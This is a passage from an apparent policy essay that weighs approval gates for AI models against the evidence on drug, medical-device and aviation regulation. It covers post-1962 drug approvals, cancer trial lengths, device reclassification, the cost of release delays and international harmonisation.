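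The complaint is strongest against the training gate, which would stop work before anyone had shown that the model was dangerous, and weaker against rules that begin when a model can affect outsiders. Drug law similarly leaves a company largely alone while it works with cells and animals, then imposes many conditions when the first person takes the drug. For AI, the corresponding moment might be when a developer tests a dangerous ability without safeguards, or gives an unreleased model access to the internet or to the company's own important systems.

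The NIH guidelines suggest how a regulator could limit the burden. The right-hand column below is only an illustration of how their four levels might apply to AI.

| Before starting, the researcher must | Example from biology | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing | most work with a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* | training and studying small models |
| notify the committee by the time work begins | breeding some low-risk genetically altered mice | routine office use of an unreleased frontier model |
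| get the committee's approval | altering the genes of a microbe that causes serious disease | testing attack skills without safeguards |
| get the committee's and the NIH's approval | making a germ resistant to a drug that doctors need to control it | letting a model train its successor with little human checking |

Most university research would stay in the first row. The last row would be the hardest to enforce, because AI already helps with so much of the work at large developers that people could stop checking it without this happening at any single experiment. A biosafety committee can check whether a room is sealed, but an AI committee would have to judge how closely a company's engineers read what their models produce, and the engineers would be under pressure to read less of it as the models got faster.

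## Would a gate on release slow research, or hand the lead to a rival?

Requiring approval before sale leaves a company free to research what it likes, but the company still pays for research from its sales or from investors who expect sales. If the requirement delays those sales or makes them less certain, the company may start fewer projects, or different ones. Economists have looked for this effect in medicine for more than fifty years. Most have found it, though they disagree about its size and about whether patients gained or lost overall.

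### New drugs after 1962

From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of about 42 drugs with previously unsold active compounds in the United States each year. In 1962 Congress began to demand evidence that drugs work, and the average fell to about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this fall the new law had caused. He fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from demand, such as the number of prescriptions. He then used it to forecast how many drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the law. The real number was far lower, and he attributed the whole difference to the law. According to Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, Peltzman thought consumers saved about $100 million a year on drugs that did not work. But they lost $300 million to $400 million because they had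 fewer new drugs and less information, and another $50 million because drug makers competed less.

Peltzman's method can't separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed around 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other possible causes of the decline in new drugs. Chemists may already have made the easier discoveries. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies, who might have become more cautious regardless of the law. Toxicology had improved, so companies might have run more tests for their own protection. The FDA told a Senate committee in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had stayed about the same. Peltzman replied that the agency's list of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of it showed a fall.

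Grabowski and his co-authors used Britain as a comparison. British companies had access to the same science and had lived through thalidomide, but Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. If research became less productive in both countries, something other than the American law was probably responsible for part of the decline. British companies also developed drugs for American patients, so the American law affected them too, and Grabowski and his co-authors expected their method to understate its effects as a result. They found no statistically significant effect from the lighter safety review that Britain introduced in 1963, but they had only eleven years of data and could easily have missed one.

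Some of the delay also had little to do with the law. FDA staff told Seidman that one official, who distrusted drug companies and thought there were enough drugs already, had been able to block heart medicines. The agency approved no new heart medicines between 1968 and 1972. It then removed the bottleneck, and William Wardell, a pharmacologist who had been one of its leading critics, told Congress in 1974 that the agency had improved markedly. Caution also sometimes protected American patients. At the Senate hearings Peltzman mentioned practolol, a heart drug that British patients could get and Americans could not. It later turned out to cause serious damage to the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s.

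### Cancer drugs that take too long to test

A gate can change which projects companies choose as well as how many. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, studied this in cancer, where a company usually has to show that its drug helps patients live longer. Showing this takes much longer when most patients would live for many years anyway than when they would otherwise die within a year or two. The economists describe two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A private company paid for the one for advanced disease, which took 3 years, and the government's National Cancer Institute paid for the one for early disease, which took 18 years.

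The same pattern appeared in a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were open to patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, about 10 per cent of whom survive for five years. Only about 6,000 were open to patients with localised cancer, about 70 per cent of whom survive that long. Around 500 aimed to prevent cancer.

Early cancers might offer fewer scientific opportunities, so the economists made two further comparisons. Among cancers for which the FDA accepts surrogate endpoints, which let trials finish sooner, longer survival was not associated with less research. They also found that long trials deterred private sponsors more than public ones. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long waits.

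Two causes could explain this, and Budish and colleagues could not tell them apart. One is that managers and investors may be impatient. The other is that patents run for a fixed term, usually starting before the trials begin, so a longer trial leaves fewer years of protected sales. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* describes a model of the second cause for devices. The model estimates that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13 per cent, though the figure depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

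AI developers rely less on patents, but their products go out of date sooner, so they have at least as much reason for impatience. Suppose a regulator accepted a month of tests for a programming assistant but wanted three years of evidence on how an AI tutor affects children. The longer requirement might be reasonable, but companies would probably build more programming assistants and fewer tutors.

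### The first device of its kind

A company that invents a new type of medical device often has to wait while the FDA works out what evidence to ask for. *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014) examined three decades of approvals of high-risk devices. The first device in a category spent 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer in review than the second. Stern estimated that the delay could cost the pioneer about 8 per cent of the revenue it expected over the product's life. For drugs, an earlier study found that the first entrant had a small advantage of just over a week.

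Unfamiliar technology does not seem to explain the delay. The FDA approved its first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some new designs into their own categories. Reviewers knew the technology well by then, but the first device in each category still waited longer. Reviews became quicker for later applicants after the FDA published clear guidelines on what an application should contain. The published version of Stern's study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), also reports that small companies are less likely to go first, perhaps because they can't afford the wait. An AI regulator could therefore shorten the delay a gate causes by publishing its requirements early, though this is difficult if its main test is secret.

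Faster review isn't always better. *Review Times and Adverse Events for Cardiovascular Devices* (Stern, Kramer and colleagues, 2017) found that high-risk heart devices with shorter reviews were more likely to have reports of harm. This correlation doesn't prove that the shorter reviews caused the harm.

### When the FDA relaxes its rules

The most direct evidence comes from medical devices that the FDA moved to a less strictly regulated class. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) compared them with similar devices whose rules stayed the same. The FDA moved twelve types, including soft contact lenses for daytime wear, from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Companies could then use the 510(k) route instead of premarket approval. In an industry survey, premarket approval cost an average of $75 million and the 510(k) route cost $24 million.

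Patents and applications for these devices rose by 140 to 337 per cent relative to the comparison groups. The number of companies applying to the FDA for the first time rose by 600 per cent, equivalent to going from only one every ten years to seven. Small companies with little experience of the FDA responded most. Reports of serious harm increased, but the increase was not statistically significant.

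Twelve types of device are a small sample, and the estimates have changed between drafts. Rogers (2023) reported a 200 per cent increase in patents and a tenfold rise in new companies. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than its size. The devices were also well understood, and the FDA had chosen them because they seemed relatively safe. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a product can fail may encourage innovation but raise the risk, and frontier AI models are at that stage.

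When the FDA moved other devices from Class II to Class I, reports of serious harm fell. Rogers suggests the companies took more care because they lost a legal defence against injured patients. The improvement was concentrated among large companies, which can't easily escape a big lawsuit by going bankrupt. Liability may therefore replace some review before sale, but mainly where the company can pay for the harm it does.

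### How a higher bar leads to more tests, or to none

Economists have also modelled how a gate can increase research. In Emeric Henry and Marco Ottaviani's model, a company pays for research bit by bit, and each result changes how likely the product seems to be good. The company continues until it has convinced the regulator or decides that more research isn't worth the money. In Daniel Carpenter and Michael Ting's model, the company also starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does.

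A simplified example shows the main result. Suppose a product has an even chance of being safe. A safe product passes a test 80 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 40 per cent of the time, so each pass doubles the odds that the product is safe. After one pass the odds are 2 to 1, or 67 per cent, and the company would launch. But the regulator wants to be 90 per cent sure, which means odds of 9 to 1. Three passes give only 8 to 1, so the company has to pass four tests instead of one.

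The higher bar can also end the project. Suppose approval is worth $100 million and the company gives up after a single failure. It has a 60 per cent chance of passing one test, so it would pay up to $60 million for that test. Its chance of passing four in a row is only about 22 per cent, and it would run 2.3 tests on average before succeeding or giving up, so it could pay at most about $9.5 million for each. If a test costs $5 million, the company does more research under the strict regulator. If a test costs $20 million, the company never starts under the strict regulator.

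Carpenter and Ezell note that these models assume the regulator knows about every test. But an AI developer could run twenty tests in private and submit only the four that went well, which would make the evidence look much stronger than it was.

Extra testing can also help a product sell. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, the small tubes that hold narrowed heart arteries open. Between 2004 and 2013, the European Union required makers to show little more than that a stent was safe, while the United States also required proof that it worked. European patients had more choice, and on average 49 per cent of the stents used there were unavailable in America. But European doctors learned about a new stent's quality from the American trials, which often continued while it was on sale in Europe, and learned almost nothing from using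 it.

Grennan and Town estimated that without trial results hardly anyone would choose a stent, and that the American testing requirement was close to the best possible. The European Union could have increased the benefit to patients and companies by 20 per cent by requiring more testing before sale. But they assumed a fixed supply of inventions, so they did not count stents that companies never developed because the trials cost too much.

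### What a month's wait costs an AI company

A patented drug can sell well for years, but a leading AI model may be out of date in months. Suppose company A plans to release a model on 1 January and expects strong sales for six months, until company B brings out a better one. A regulator could delay only A's release by a month, or it could delay both.

| | Nobody waits | Only A waits | Both wait |
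|---|---|---|---|
| A releases its model | 1 January | 1 February | 1 February |
| B releases a better one | 1 July | 1 July | 1 August |
| A's time in front | 6 months | 5 months | 6 months |

If only A waits a month, it loses a sixth of its six-month best selling period, and with a 90-day wait it would lose half. A drug with twelve years of protection left would lose only 0.7 per cent of that time to a one-month wait. If both companies wait, the whole release schedule moves back once, and every later model still gets its six months.

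Even if every company waits the same month, the public gets each improvement a month late, and investors wait a month longer for their money. If a model cost $1 billion to develop and investors expect a return of 10 per cent a year, the extra month costs them about $8 million, or less than 1 per cent of the investment. A loss of that size is unlikely to change a company's research plans, but losing a sixth of a model's revenue might.

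Unequal waits are therefore the greater danger to research budgets, and a regulator could impose them without meaning to. It might have only one team of testers and put the second application in a queue, or take longer over an unfamiliar design. The American interventions of June 2026 were also unequal, because they held back Anthropic and OpenAI while their competitors' models stayed on sale. A fixed deadline for the regulator would help, especially if the developer could release the model once the deadline was missed. Drug companies have a similar rule for trials, which they can start after 30 days if the FDA doesn't object.

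Even equal waits would hurt startups more than large developers, which can keep earning money from their older models during a review. All developers would also lose a month of learning from users, who find faults and uses that testers miss. A limited preview could make up for part of that loss.

### The gap between the laboratory and the market

A wait also leaves the public with an older model than the one the developer is using. METR measures models by the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that they can complete half the time. In November 2026 it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. If the public's model is *t* months behind, the laboratory's model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

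2^(*t*/3.6)

The last column below assumes that the laboratory's model can manage 24-hour tasks.

| Wait | Comparable period in medicine | Factor | Tasks the public's model can manage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | the FDA's time to object to a new drug trial | 1.2 | 20 hours |
| 3 months | the FDA's goal for a 510(k) | 1.8 | 13.5 hours |
| 10 months | the FDA's goal for a standard drug review | 6.9 | 3.5 hours |

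A ten-month review that might be acceptable for a heart drug would therefore leave the public with a far weaker AI model. For a given wait, the factor stays the same while the trend lasts, but the gap in hours grows. A three-month wait creates a gap of about 10 hours now, and would create one of about 105 hours once laboratories had models that could manage 240-hour tasks.

Most of the tasks used in the measure involve software, and people can check the answers more easily than in much ordinary work. A model that succeeds half the time may be too unreliable for a customer to use unsupervised. Doubling the length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't double its value to a hospital or a school, and task length doesn't measure how much harm the model could do. The calculation also counts the whole wait as extra delay, but developers already keep models back for their own tests, so a regulator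 that worked alongside them would add less.

### Would a foreign rival take the lead?

Supporters of a release gate can argue that it would not weaken a country's research. The country would keep its chips, its researchers and its best models. Developers could keep improving those models during a review, and the government could use them for defence. Foreign companies would have to pass the same gate before selling their models in the country, so the gate would give them no advantage there.

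The main argument against a gate is that developers need customers to stay strong in research. While an American model waits for approval, a company in Brazil or India may build its products on a Chinese one. It may not switch when the American model arrives, since replacing a model can take months. The Chinese developer would then have the revenue to buy more computers and the feedback to improve its next model. Over several generations of models, a small delay could lead to a lasting loss of business.

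The effect of a gate on release depends largely on where the law applies. After 1962, American drug companies increasingly launched their discoveries in Britain first. They kept their foreign customers, although American law made it hard to export a drug still under review and some companies had to build factories abroad. An AI developer could serve foreign customers without building anything there. But if the United States controlled only releases at home, Americans would get American models last, and a foreign criminal could use a model not yet approved in the United States to attack American networks. If the law covered releases everywhere, it would protect Americans better, but the companies would lose more business abroad.

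China's own filing system does little to even things out, because it doesn't stop a Chinese developer from serving other countries.

How long a review takes matters as much as what it covers. The best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the leading closed ones, so an American developer would usually still be ahead if it released its model after a one-month review, but not after a ten-month one.

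American officials seem to have reasoned similarly. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* links the cut in the proposed review from 90 days to 30 with concerns about competitiveness. In the six-month example, that cut would reduce a single company's loss from half its selling period to a sixth. Officials evidently thought three months was too long and one month was acceptable. They may have been wrong, and because the process is voluntary, their choice doesn't show how long a compulsory wait they would have accepted.

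A country with a weaker gate can also benefit from a stricter country's work, as Europe did with stents. If an American regulator published its tests of AI models, foreign customers could use the results without having had to wait for them. Such effects are common in medicine. Dubois (2025) concludes in *Pharmaceutical Regulation and Incentives for Innovation in an International Perspective* that countries need to cooperate for their separate drug policies to support innovation worldwide.

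### How drug and aviation regulators came to share standards

Aviation regulators had to cooperate early because aircraft cross borders. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, a country accepts another country's airworthiness certificates if that country's standards meet an agreed minimum. A foreign airliner can therefore land without a new inspection of its design. The convention doesn't oblige a country to approve the design for its own airlines. Regulators have made further agreements that let them rely on much of each other's work when approving designs. One between the United States and the European Union took effect in 2011.

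These agreements depend on trust. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in 2019, China, the European Union and many other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. The European regulator then carried out its own review and let the aircraft return to service in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

Drug regulators started later, largely because companies were tired of repeating the same studies for different countries. In 1990 regulators and drug companies from the United States, Europe and Japan founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation. In 1996 it agreed on standards for running trials, and in 2000 on a common format for applications. China's regulator joined in 2017. The United States and the European Union also rely on each other's inspections of drug factories.

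Drug regulators have been much slower to give up the final decision. The FDA and its European counterpart can read the same trial results and reach different conclusions. Britain has gone further than most by offering, since 2024, a faster route for drugs that the FDA or certain other foreign regulators have already approved, but it can still refuse those drugs.

Friendly governments could similarly agree on tests for AI before they agreed on approvals. If they also agreed on the length of the review, companies in those countries would all wait equally long, and none would lose its lead to another because of the review. The classified American test of hacking skills would be hard to share even with allies, and almost impossible to share with China.

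Even if China and the United States both promised to hold new models back for three months, each would suspect the other's developers of using them internally to build the next generation. Such use would be harder to check than a foreign aircraft, which inspectors can examine when it lands, or a foreign drug factory, which a regulator can visit.
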